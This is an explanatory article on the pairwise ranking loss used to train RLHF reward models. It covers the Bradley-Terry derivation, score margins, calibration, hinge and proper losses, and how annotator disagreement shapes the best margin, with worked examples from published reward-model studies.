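# The pairwise ranking loss of reward models: what it rewards, and why a correct ordering can come with a small score margin

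## What is a reward model, and where does its training loss come from?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score. Responses that people like better should get higher scores. Developers use these scores to train chatbots and other language models. They usually train the reward model on pairs of responses in which somebody has marked one as better. The standard loss function for this training, the pairwise ranking loss, depends only on the difference between the two scores.

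The developer Skywork printed the same arithmetic problem in the documentation of two of its reward models. Jane has 12 apples, gives 4 away, buys 1 more and splits what she has equally among herself and her two siblings. One response divides nine apples by three people and answers 3. The other leaves Jane out, divides nine by two, gets 4.5 and answers 4. The larger model, with 27 billion parameters, scores the right answer 0.5625 and the wrong answer −8.5, a gap of 9.06. The smaller one, with 8 billion, scores them 13.6875 and −9.1875, a gap of 22.88. Both models put the right answer first, but its score and its lead over the wrong answer differ greatly between them.

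### What the scores are for

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, giving each action a number, called the reward, and making highly rewarded actions more likely. Nobody can write down a formula for a good summary or a helpful reply, so the reward has to come from human judgment. Asking a person to judge every output would cost far too much, so a reward model learns from a small number of human judgments and then scores the outputs that people haven't judged. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ran two million training episodes, and 5,000 human comparisons were enough for their simpler tasks.

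Asking people to compare pairs of outputs avoids the need for consistent scores. Ziegler and colleagues found early on that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as absolute scores. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) also gives inconsistent reward values as the reason for showing people two outputs at a time.

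Projects collect comparisons in different ways. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a language model, saw two replies at each turn and picked the more helpful and honest one. They could also indicate how strongly they preferred it. The researchers discarded the comparisons with the weakest preference and gave the rest equal weight, so the training data did not distinguish a narrow choice from an obvious one. The preferred reply in each comparison is called the chosen response, and the other is the rejected response. In the apple problem, the correct answer can be the chosen response.

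### From a language model to a single number

Most reward models are built from language models. A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for each of them, layer by layer. The vector from the last layer is called the hidden state. One more layer, the unembedding layer, converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. To build a reward model, engineers replace the unembedding layer with a linear layer that has a single output and usually starts from random weights.

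Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives code for the usual version. The network reads the prompt and the response together, and the linear layer receives the hidden state at the last token. These language models read from left to right, so only at the last position does the hidden state reflect the whole text. If h is that vector, w the weights of the linear layer and b its constant term, then

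score = w · h + b

and for two responses to the same prompt

score difference = w · (h of the chosen response − h of the rejected response).

The constant b cancels, leaving the distance between the two hidden states along one direction, w. Training adjusts w and, in the usual setup, also the network that produces the hidden states.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To train on comparisons, one needs an assumption that connects scores with choices. The usual one comes from food tasting. Ralph Bradley, a statistician, worked on sensory tests, where people can say which of two samples they prefer but "no natural measuring scale is available", as Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, put it. In 1952 he and Milton Terry proposed to give every item a positive number, its worth π, and to assume that

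P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

In one of Bradley and Terry's examples, two judges compared roast pork from hogs raised on three different diets. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had used the same formula for chess tournaments in the late 1920s, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023).

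Bradley works through a taste test of four versions of a product. The fitted worths are 0.519 for the second version and 0.108 for the first, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the second should win 0.519 / (0.519 + 0.108), or 83 percent, of their comparisons. Tasters picked it in 112 of 140, or 80 percent. No taster compared the third version with the fourth, but the model can still estimate that the third would win 62 percent of the time, because both were compared with the first two. A reward model has to make the same kind of inference, but from the text of responses that appeared in no comparison.

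The formula restricts which preferences the model can represent. It forces odds to multiply, so if A beats B at three to one and B beats C at two to one, A must beat C at six to one. It cannot fit circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Bradley reports that the model usually fitted well in food technology and consumer testing, and that where it failed, one item often had some characteristic that the others lacked. Such failures might be more common with chatbot replies, which can differ in tone, length, accuracy and willingness to answer at all. Other curves are also possible. An older model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone uses one based on the normal distribution, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually give very similar fits.

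### Deriving the loss

Worths have to be positive, while a linear layer can return any number. The derivation therefore begins by setting the worth of a response to the exponential of its score. Let the chosen response have score r and the rejected one score s. Then

P(chosen beats rejected) = exp(r) / (exp(r) + exp(s)).

Dividing the top and the bottom by exp(r) gives

P = 1 / (1 + exp(s − r)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)) = σ(Δ), where Δ = r − s.

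The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The two scores now appear only through their difference Δ, the score margin.

The next step is maximum likelihood: look for the network weights under which the recorded preferences would have been most probable. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of all N of them together is the product σ(Δ₁) · σ(Δ₂) · … · σ(Δₙ), with n = N. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. A minus sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum, and dividing by N gives an average per pair:

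loss = −(1/N) · [log σ(Δ₁) + log σ(Δ₂) + … + log σ(Δₙ)].

This is the pairwise ranking loss. Many papers and programs write it in a second way, which follows in one line from the definition of the sigmoid:

−log σ(Δ) = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−Δ))] = log (1 + exp(−Δ)) = log (1 + exp(s − r)).

Lambert points out that the logarithm has to come before the averaging. Suppose one model gives two recorded preferences probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and another gives both 0.7. The average probability is 0.7 for each model, so averaging first would score them equally. Maximum likelihood favours the second model because it gives the two preferences together a probability of 0.49, compared with 0.45 for the first.

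One can also read the formula as binary classification, as *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) does. The classifier predicts which of the two responses the annotator chose, and it is trained on a hard label, which is either 1 or 0 with no value in between to express uncertainty.

### How it came to language models

The loss was applied to Atari games and simulated robots before it was applied to language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of clips of these tasks, each one to two seconds long. They fitted a reward function to the choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, adding up the rewards over each clip. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to text, with people picking the best of four continuations. Their formula divides the exponential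 of the winner's score by the sum of all four exponentials, which reduces to the Bradley-Terry model when there are only two options.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used plain pairs and the loss in the form derived above, on a dataset of 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions of all kinds. Annotators ranked between four and nine responses at once, which yields six pairs for a ranking of four and 36 for a ranking of nine. Pairs from the same prompt are far from independent because they share responses, so the researchers kept them together in training and averaged the loss over them.

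*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares Bradley-Terry reward models with other designs, including generative reward models and language models that act as judges. Lambert still calls the Bradley-Terry kind the most common.

### Scores have no zero, but they do have a scale

Adding 100 to the score of every response to the apple problem does not change the margin, because (r + 100) − (s + 100) = r − s, so the win probability and the loss stay the same too. The constant can differ between prompts, because the loss only compares responses to the same prompt. No amount of preference data can therefore determine where zero lies. The larger Skywork model gives the right answer a score of 0.5625, which means little on its own and does not imply that the answer is barely acceptable.

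Practitioners set the zero point of the scores by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores after training so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with answers their annotators had written. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, part of the documentation for a widely used training library, describes an optional loss term that pulls scores towards zero.

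Multiplying every score by a positive factor other than 1 keeps the responses in the same order but changes every probability except one half. A margin of 1 corresponds to a probability of 0.73. Doubling the scores raises that margin to 2 and the probability to 0.88, while halving them lowers the margin to 0.5 and the probability to 0.62. The margin is the natural logarithm of the odds, so each additional point multiplies the odds by about 2.72. Elo, the chess rating, uses the same scale in different units. Bai and colleagues convert one point of score into about 174 Elo points, which puts the apple answers nearly 1,600 Elo points apart for the larger Skywork model and almost 4,000 for the smaller.

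Some normalisations change this scale. Ziegler and colleagues normalise their scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Shifting the mean doesn't affect the probabilities, because the margins stay the same. Rescaling the variance multiplies every margin by a constant, so the sigmoid of a margin may no longer be the probability fitted in training.

### Margin, accuracy, win probability and calibration

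The score margin Δ of a pair is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. It is positive when the model ranks the pair correctly. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin, however small. The win probability is σ(Δ), read as the chance that a person prefers the chosen response.

Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same dialogue data in different orders and averaged each pair's margin across the models. Three of their pairs are useful to compare with the apples example. In one, the user asks for a singer's home address, and the chosen response refuses while the rejected one complies. In another, the user wants help with a running routine, and both responses only ask what kind. In the third, about studying for a test, the models score the rejected response so far above the chosen one that Wang and colleagues treat the label as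 a mistake.

| Pair | Score margin | Right order? | Win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples, Skywork 8B | 22.875 | yes | 0.9999999999 |
| Singer's address, mean of ten models | 9.16 | yes | 0.9999 |
| Apples, Skywork 27B | 9.0625 | yes | 0.9999 |
| Running routine, mean of ten models | 0.0027 | yes | 0.5007 |
| Studying for a test, mean of ten models | −5.86 | no | 0.0028 |

The first four rows count equally as successes for ranking accuracy, although the win probability in the fourth is close to 50%, because accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin. The field mostly reports accuracy. *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, measures how often a model ranks the best response above the alternatives. The two Skywork models had similar scores on the original RewardBench, 94.3 and 93.1, even though they space their scores for the apple answers differently. Hugging Face's training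 library logs accuracy and average margin separately for each run.

A reward model is calibrated if the win probabilities implied by its score margins match how often people prefer each response. Bai and colleagues check this by sorting pairs by the gap between their two scores and counting how often people preferred the higher-scored response. If the model is calibrated, people should prefer that response in about 73 percent of pairs with a gap of 1 and about 88 percent of pairs with a gap of 2. A single pair can't show whether a model is calibrated. At the margin the larger Skywork model gives the apples pair, people should pick the wrong answer about once in 8,600 comparisons, which a very large study could just about test. At the smaller model's margin, they should pick it about once in 8.6 billion.

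Researchers differ on whether a reward model needs more than a correct ranking. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that it only has to preserve the ranking, a property they call order consistency, so any increasing transformation of the true reward is enough. By that standard, the two Skywork models do equally well on the apples example. Bai and colleagues use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, and they also want a given gain in score to correspond to a predictable rise in how often people prefer the result.

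## What does the loss reward?

The pairwise ranking loss falls whenever a pair's score margin grows, whether or not the pair is already in the right order. A further increase lowers the loss substantially while the order is wrong, but very little once it is clearly right.

### Loss and gradient at different margins

Training lowers the loss in small steps. At each step a program computes the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to every weight in the network, and shifts the weights a little in the downhill direction. For a single pair, the loss log(1 + exp(−Δ)) has this slope with respect to the margin:

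d loss / dΔ = −exp(−Δ) / (1 + exp(−Δ)) = −(1 − σ(Δ)).

The slope is negative, so a larger margin lowers the loss. Its size, 1 − σ(Δ), is the probability the model gives to the choice the annotator did not make.

| Score margin Δ | Win probability | Loss | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.644 | 0.475 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
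| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The last column is only one part of the update to the weights. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) splits the update into this prediction error and a second factor, which depends on the distance between the two responses' hidden states. Two pairs with the same margin can therefore change the weights by different amounts.

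When a pair is badly misordered, the gradient size approaches 1, so each further point in the wrong direction adds about 1 to the loss. The pair about studying for a test, with a margin of −5.86, has a loss of 5.863. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) lists the loss at four margins: 0.0486 at 3, 0.3133 at 1, 1.3133 at −1 and 3.0486 at −3. Swapping the two scores of a correctly ordered pair with margin Δ raises the loss by exactly Δ, because log(1 + exp(Δ)) − log(1 + exp(−Δ)) = Δ.

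At a margin of zero the loss is ln 2, or about 0.693, the same as for a model that gives each response in every pair a 50% chance of being preferred. The loss changes smoothly through this point. As a pair's margin rises from −0.1 to 0.1, its loss falls from 0.744 to 0.644 and its gradient size from 0.525 to 0.475. Ranking accuracy changes abruptly at zero, where the pair switches from incorrect to correct.

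For large margins, the loss is close to exp(−Δ), so each extra point of margin divides the loss by about 2.72. The apple answers, which are 22.88 points apart under the smaller Skywork model, have a loss of about 0.0000000001. Because the loss never reaches zero, a wider margin would lower it further, which is why margins can keep growing in long training.

Because the gradient shrinks so fast as the margin grows, most of it comes from pairs that the model has wrong or nearly tied. One pair with a margin of −2 has as much gradient as 49 pairs with a margin of 4. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues describe Bradley-Terry training as maximising the distance between the two rewards, a common description that is not quite right. If the average margin were the objective, going from 100 to 101 would count as much as going from −1 to 0. A model with half its pairs at 100 and the other half at −50 would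 do well by that measure, with an average margin of 25, but its average pairwise ranking loss would also be 25, about 36 times that of a coin toss.

### Perfect order, higher loss

Suppose that model A orders every pair correctly, always with a margin of 0.1. Model B gives 90 percent of the pairs a margin of 3 and gets the other 10 percent wrong, with a margin of −1. Then

loss of A = 0.644

loss of B = 0.9 × 0.0486 + 0.1 × 1.3133 = 0.175.

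A orders every pair correctly and B only 90 percent of them, but B's loss is much lower. Three quarters of B's loss comes from the pairs it gets wrong, but it orders the rest so confidently that they add little loss, which keeps its average below A's. For 100 pairs, A would give the full set of recorded preferences a probability of about 10⁻²⁸, and B about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸.

B could be much worse and still have a lower loss than A. If 47 percent of its pairs had a margin of −1 and the rest a margin of 3, its loss would be 0.643, just below A's, although its ordering would be hardly better than chance. If B instead kept its error rate of 10 percent, the margin on those errors would have to fall to about −6 before its loss equaled A's.

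A's margins are too small to give a low loss. Multiplying all its scores by 30 would raise every margin to 3 and reduce the loss to 0.049, well below B's, without changing the order. Multiplying B's scores by 30 would move the margins on its errors to −30 and raise its average loss to 3.

Model A is clearly better for picking the preferred response in each of these pairs, and it is also better by the order consistency standard that Sun and Shen propose. But it is a poor source of probabilities, because it assigns only about 52 percent to choices that annotators made every time.

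### What a low loss guarantees

There is still a firm link between loss and ordering, and it takes only a few lines to prove. Count a tie as an error. If a pair is misordered or tied, its margin is at most 0, so its loss is at least ln 2. If the order is right, the loss is at least above 0. In both cases

(1 for an error, 0 otherwise) ≤ loss / ln 2.

Averaging both sides over all pairs gives

error rate ≤ average loss / ln 2.

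*Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) uses the same step in a more general proof that includes a target margin. Setting that margin to zero gives this version.

The bound allows an error rate of up to 25 percent for model B, whose actual error rate is 10 percent. For model A it allows 93 percent, though the actual rate is 0, so it is nearly useless. The bound becomes informative at low losses, where an average loss below 0.069 guarantees at least 90 percent accuracy. With N pairs, an average loss below ln 2 / N guarantees that all of them are in order, because a single error would add at least that much to the average. For the 64,832 comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, this threshold is about 0.00001. The bound only covers the pairs used to measure the loss, so a low training loss doesn't guarantee good ordering on new pairs.

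A model can order most pairs correctly and still have a high loss. If it orders every pair correctly, its average loss is between 0 and ln 2 (about 0.69), but with even one error, the loss has no upper limit. For example, a model with a margin of 3 on 90 percent of pairs and −8 on the other 10 percent has an average loss of 0.84, which is worse than the ln 2 it would get by giving every response the same score.

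Mohri and Zhong also prove a negative result that seems to contradict the bound but is compatible with it. They state in their abstract that minimising the loss to zero "can leave the true ranking error arbitrarily high". The theorem behind this claim concerns excess loss, which is the loss minus the lowest value that any model of the given class can reach. The proof uses a single pair of responses so similar that no model in the class can separate their scores by more than a tiny amount, say 0.01. The best model then has a loss of at least 0.688, and a model that scores everything 0 has a loss of 0.693. The excess loss of the model that scores everything 0 is therefore at most 0.005, yet it fails to order the pair, while the best model orders it correctly. The bound still holds because both losses are near ln 2, where it guarantees almost nothing.

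The theorem also requires a limit on how much the models can scale their scores, because a network that could multiply its scores freely could turn any difference, however small, into a large one. Mohri and Zhong show that if scaling is unlimited and some model can order a finite set of pairs without error, then a loss that goes to zero brings the ranking error to zero. In practice, we may learn little from a loss close to the best achievable one about the order of two responses that are nearly identical to the network, which is a narrower lesson than the abstract suggests.

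### Why not count the errors?

If the aim is a correct ranking, the obvious choice is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a misordered pair and 0 for a correctly ordered one. Its average is the error rate. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) uses this loss to define the risk that a trained model should keep low, but it studies other losses for training.

Gradient training can't minimize the 0-1 loss directly, because the slope of the loss is zero almost everywhere. A tiny change in the weights changes every score a little, but it almost never flips the order of a pair, so the number of errors stays the same. The loss jumps only at a margin of exactly zero, where its slope is undefined. If every pair had a margin of −0.1, a small increase in each margin would put them all in the right order, but the gradient would still be zero.

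Training therefore uses a substitute loss whose slope pushes the scores towards the correct order. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares a family of such losses. The main requirement is that the loss decreases at a margin of zero, so that training pushes tied pairs towards the correct order. The pairwise ranking loss meets this requirement because its slope there is −0.5. The paper plots this loss divided by ln 2, which makes it equal 1 at zero and never fall below the 0-1 loss. The average loss divided by ln 2 is therefore an upper bound on the error rate.

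Counting also gives every error the same weight. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) measures how far the rejected response outscores the chosen one in each misordered pair, to separate borderline errors from confident ones. The pairwise ranking loss makes this distinction during training, since a pair with a margin of −0.1 has a loss of 0.744 and one with a margin of −6 has a loss of just over 6.

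### The hinge loss stops at a target

The hinge loss comes from support vector machines, an older type of classifier. It is

hinge loss = max(0, m − Δ),

where m is a target margin that the developer chooses. Below the target the slope is −1, for slightly and badly misordered pairs alike. At the target the loss reaches zero, and from there on a larger margin brings no benefit. With m = 1, a pair at 4 contributes nothing to the update, whereas under the pairwise ranking loss it still contributes a little. The hinge loss has a kink at m, but gradient training copes with a kink at one point. It cannot cope with a slope that is zero almost everywhere.

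The choice of target decides how the hinge loss ranks the two models from the example.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Lower for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0 | 0.10 | A |
| Hinge loss, m = 0 | 0 | 0.10 | A |
| Hinge loss, m = 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | B |
| Pairwise ranking loss | 0.644 | 0.175 | B |

The switch happens at a target of about 0.22, above which A's small margins fall too far short. *RePO* (2025), a paper on training language models directly on preferences, argues that the shape with m = 0 is the best convex substitute for counting errors. On its own, however, that shape also gives zero loss to a model that scores all responses the same, which a positive target prevents.

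Tang and colleagues describe how the hinge loss and the pairwise ranking loss differ on separable data, meaning pairs that some setting of the model can order without error. The hinge loss leads to the boundary that leaves the most room between the two groups. The pairwise ranking loss leads to a similar boundary but keeps pushing the predictions away from it.

### Proper scoring rules

The pairwise ranking loss has a property that neither the error count nor the hinge loss shares. Suppose 70 percent of people would prefer the first of two responses, and a model predicts a win probability of p for it. Averaged over the people one might ask, the loss is

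expected loss = −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p).

If annotators prefer one response to another 70% of the time, a model that predicts this preference with probability p = 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.693. The expected loss falls to 0.611 at p = 0.7, then rises to 0.765 at 0.9 and 1.389 at 0.99. In general, for a true probability η, the slope of the expected loss with respect to p is (p − η) / (p(1 − p)), so the loss is lowest at p = η. Since the margin is the log-odds of p, the best margin is finite when annotators disagree.

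Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, call a loss proper if predicting the true probability always gives the lowest expected loss, and strictly proper if no other prediction gives an equally low expected loss. Statisticians call such losses proper scoring rules. The logarithmic loss is strictly proper. The 0-1 loss is proper but not strictly proper, because in the example every prediction above one half gives the same 30 percent error rate.

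Reid and Williamson also present a result that explains why a correct ordering with a small margin has such a large loss. They write a proper loss as a weighted sum of error counts at different thresholds. The ordinary error count uses a single threshold of one half, so a pair is an error unless the chosen response's win probability is above it. The logarithmic loss uses every threshold c between 0 and 1. A win probability of p is below all the thresholds from p to 1, and each of these errors has a weight of 1/c, so the loss is the integral of 1/c from p to 1, which is −log p. Model A's win probability of 0.525 is above the threshold of one half, but the errors at all the thresholds between 0.525 and 1 add up to a loss of 0.644.

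When the expected loss is near its minimum, the predicted probabilities must also be close to the true ones. *Surrogate regret bounds for generalized classification performance metrics* (2015) classifies the logarithmic loss as 4-strongly proper, which means that its expected value exceeds the minimum by at least twice the squared error in the probability. If a reward model's expected loss is within 0.02 of what the true probabilities would give, its win probabilities are off by at most 0.1 in root mean square.

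With the hinge loss, the best margin does not show how many people prefer a response. With m = 1, the best margin for a single pair is 1 whether 51 or 99 percent of people prefer the first response. *Comment on "Support Vector Machines with Applications"* concludes that minimising the hinge loss cannot amount to fitting a probability model. *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (2012) likewise notes that the hinge loss leads to the right sign but not to meaningful probabilities.

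With more than two responses, the hinge loss can even fail to recover the order. Suppose people prefer X to Y 60 percent of the time, Y to Z 55 percent and X to Z 65 percent, with equally many comparisons of each kind. For each pair alone, the expected hinge loss is lowest at a margin of 1, but if X is 1 above Y and Y is 1 above Z, then X is 2 above Z. The scores with the lowest expected hinge loss overall are 1 for X and 0 for both Y and Z, which ties Y and Z even though people prefer Y. The pairwise ranking loss puts X about 0.41 above Y and Y about 0.20 above Z, which reproduces all three percentages. *Ranking with Abstention* (2023) cites a proof that the pairwise hinge loss can also lead to a suboptimal order in bipartite ranking, where every item is either good or bad, along with positive guarantees for the logistic loss.

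Sun and Shen point out that the Bradley-Terry model tries to get both the order and the probabilities right, which is potentially harder than getting the order alone. In practice, aiming for the probabilities too seems to worsen the ordering little or not at all. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, trained a reward model with 27 billion parameters on the same 80,000 or so pairs with different losses. On RewardBench, the pairwise ranking loss scored 93.8 and the hinge loss 93.3. With around 3,000 test pairs, chance alone can move such a score by half a point, so the two losses performed about equally well. RewardBench also checks only the order, so the comparison cannot show how each loss affected the margins.

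A loss that classifies each response separately as chosen or rejected, and so depends on the absolute scores, did clearly worst in that test, at 87.6. Sun and Shen propose an alternative of this kind and report good results across more than 12,000 training runs with varied models and data, so the poor score may be partly due to Skywork's set-up.

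## When is a small score margin the right answer?

A small score margin is correct when people are almost evenly split over two responses. In that case, the pairwise ranking loss is lowest when the two scores are close together. A model that scores them far apart has a higher loss, even if it puts the more popular response first.

### The best margin when people disagree

Suppose that a share p of people prefer the first of two responses. Which response counts as chosen now depends on whom one asks, so let Δ be the score of the first response minus the score of the second. Everyone who prefers the first adds log(1 + exp(−Δ)) to the loss. Everyone who prefers the second adds the same amount plus Δ, because swapping two scores raises the loss by the margin between them. The average is

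expected loss = log(1 + exp(−Δ)) + (1 − p) · Δ.

Because the logarithmic loss is a proper scoring rule, this average is lowest when the win probability equals the true share, σ(Δ) = p. Solving for Δ gives

best Δ = ln(p / (1 − p)).

| Share p preferring the first response | Best margin | Expected loss at the best margin | Expected loss at a margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.693 | 1.549 |
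| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.688 | 1.399 |
| 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.583 | 0.859 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.325 | 0.349 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.056 | 0.079 |

Model A in the earlier example gave every pair a margin of 0.1 and had a high loss because the annotators preferred the chosen response every time. If only 52.5 percent of them had preferred it, a margin of 0.1 would have minimized the loss.

The third column gives the lowest expected loss that any choice of scores can reach, given the disagreement in the labels. For a 73 to 27 split, this minimum is 0.58. A training loss that levels off there may be as good as the data allow, even though a model that gives every response the same score already has a loss of 0.69. Disagreement also limits ranking accuracy. If the less popular response is preferred in 27 percent of the labels, no model can match the labels on more than 73 percent of new pairs, except by luck.

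A margin that is too wide can raise the expected loss much more than one that is too narrow. When 73 percent of labels favor one response, any margin above about 2.2 gives a higher expected loss than a margin of 0. At 55 percent, moving from a margin of 0 to the best margin lowers the expected loss by only 0.005.

### How much do annotators disagree?

Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on about 63 percent of comparisons, a rate the team called poor. The team had selected the workers for how well they wrote and had not filtered them by agreement. For InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the people who labelled the training data agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, while a separate group who had produced none of that data agreed 77.3 percent of the time.

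Carelessness is probably not the main reason labellers disagree. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries themselves, they agreed with each other only 73 percent of the time, about as often as their labellers did. Agreement among labellers ranged from about 65 percent for the least proficient on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries sampled from the same model, to about 85 percent for the most proficient on the easiest. Agreement also depends on what people judge. In the annotation for *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, students agreed on 70 percent of comparisons for helpfulness and 86 percent for harmlessness.

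An agreement rate is not the same thing as p. Two people agree if both pick the first response or both pick the second, so if each picks the first with probability p,

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

and, for p of at least one half,

p = (1 + √(2 · agreement − 1)) / 2.

An agreement rate of 72.6 percent gives a p of about 0.84 and a best margin of about 1.6. The second InstructGPT group's rate of 77.3 percent gives a p of 0.87 and a best margin of 1.9. Anthropic's 63 percent gives a p of about 0.75 and a best margin of about 1.1 if researchers and crowdworkers have the same preferences, which they may not.

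These figures would hold if all pairs were equally divisive. At the other extreme, people would be unanimous on 45.2 percent of the pairs and toss a coin on the remaining 54.8 percent. Their agreement would still be 0.452 + 0.548 / 2, or 72.6 percent, but the best margin would be zero for the coin-toss pairs and have no upper limit for the unanimous ones. The ceiling on ranking accuracy would fall from 84 percent to 73. Real datasets presumably lie in between, so an average agreement rate is a poor guide to the right margin for any particular pair. A reward model with 73 percent accuracy could already be at its ceiling or have 11 points left to gain.

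### Learning a split from single labels

The formula for the best margin requires p, which nobody knows for a given pair. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) points out that large preference datasets typically contain each comparison only once. With a single label, the observed share of labels favoring the chosen response is 100 percent, so the loss for that pair alone keeps falling as the margin widens.

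The evidence for keeping a margin small has to come from other pairs. Suppose a network represents the difference between a detailed and a brief response almost identically in 100 pairs, and annotators preferred the detailed one in 73 of them. The total loss is then lowest if the detailed response scores about 1.0 higher than the brief one in every pair. But if the network can tell the pairs apart, it can fit each label separately, and each margin grows in the direction of its label.

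Close splits take a lot of data to detect. The difference between 55 and 50 percent reaches two standard errors only after about 400 labels on similar pairs. Even so, one pass over a large dataset can be enough to get the probabilities about right. Bai and colleagues, for example, found their models very well calibrated on held-out helpfulness data.

If several people label each pair, the observed share can be used directly as a soft label. With c for the share of annotators who prefer the first response, the loss becomes

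−c · log σ(Δ) − (1 − c) · log(1 − σ(Δ)),

and its minimum is at ln(c / (1 − c)). Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use a label of one half when a person has no preference, which makes zero the best margin. Shares from a handful of people are coarse, though. Four annotators can only produce best margins of 0 or 1.1 in either direction, or one without limit if all four agree. With a true share of 84 percent, all four would pick the same response about half the time, although the best margin is only about 1.6.

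Many projects instead keep only the majority vote, which changes the right margin. If 73 percent of people prefer a response, it wins a vote among three of them 82 percent of the time, which raises the best margin from 1.0 to 1.5. As more voters are added, even a response that 55 percent prefer ends up winning nearly always, and its best margin grows without limit. Stiennon and colleagues found that a vote of three labellers agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for single labellers. So voting can make the labels more reliable, but a model trained on them learns how often a response wins the vote, which is usually more extreme than the share of people who prefer it.

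Disagreement also makes the size of a margin meaningful. If everybody prefers A to B and B to C, scores of 3, 2 and 1 put the three in the right order, but so do scores of 300, 2 and 1, and nobody can tell from the labels whether A is far ahead of B or only slightly. If 90 percent prefer A to B and 60 percent prefer B to C, the loss is lowest when A scores 2.2 above B and B scores 0.4 above C. Knox and colleagues prove a related result for reinforcement learning. Under the usual preference model, even unlimited preferences are not guaranteed to reveal a reward function equivalent to the true one if they contain no noise.

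### Do trained models give divided pairs small margins?

A January 2024 experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that small margins are at least correlated with unreliable labels. It used the ten 7-billion-parameter reward models, built on Llama 2, that produced the average margins for the singer's address, the running routine and the test. The models trained for one epoch on the dialogue data of Bai and colleagues, about 170,000 comparisons, with a tenth set aside for validation.

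About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative average margin, even though the models had trained on those labels. Many more were just above zero. Wang and colleagues take the negative margins as a sign of wrong labels. Some of the labels surely are wrong, but ordinary disagreement would produce the same pattern. If 75 percent of people preferred one response in every pair, a quarter of the labels would record the minority's choice, and a perfect reward model would give exactly those pairs a negative margin. The 63 percent agreement on this data corresponds to a share of about 75 percent, but I would not put too much weight on the match because it depends on all pairs being equally divisive.

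Wang and colleagues checked the labels by having GPT-4 relabel the validation pairs, then sorted the pairs by average margin and compared the two sets of labels in groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6 percent of the original labels in the group with the highest margins and 16.4 percent in the group with the lowest, which were negative. Near zero, it agreed with 54.4 percent, close to chance. GPT-4 is only one judge, and its labels don't show how many people would have picked each response, but the pattern fits the idea that a margin near zero means the two responses are about equally good.

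The ten models also agreed most closely on these pairs. When Wang and colleagues divided the training data into 20 groups by average margin, the standard deviation across models was low and stable in the middle groups and rose towards both ends. The standard deviation was 0.22 for the running routine, which had an average margin of 0.0027, and 0.99 for the singer's address. The routine's near-zero average therefore did not come from large margins in opposite directions cancelling out. However, the ten models share the same design, so they may all have failed to learn a real difference.

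Wang and colleagues then trained models from scratch on each tenth of the data. Models trained on the two tenths with the lowest margins did worse than chance on the validation set, and flipping the labels in those tenths improved the results. Models trained on the next two tenths were about 50 percent accurate, so they learned almost nothing from the labels on near-tied pairs about which response people prefer in other pairs.

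Pairs labeled by several people give less encouraging evidence. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39 percent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers excluded pairs where no annotator had more than a slight preference. Most of the disagreement came from taste or unclear requests. Length played a part in about 40 percent of the cases they examined. Errors in a response played a part in 14 percent of the cases from MultiPref and 24 percent of those from HelpSteer2.

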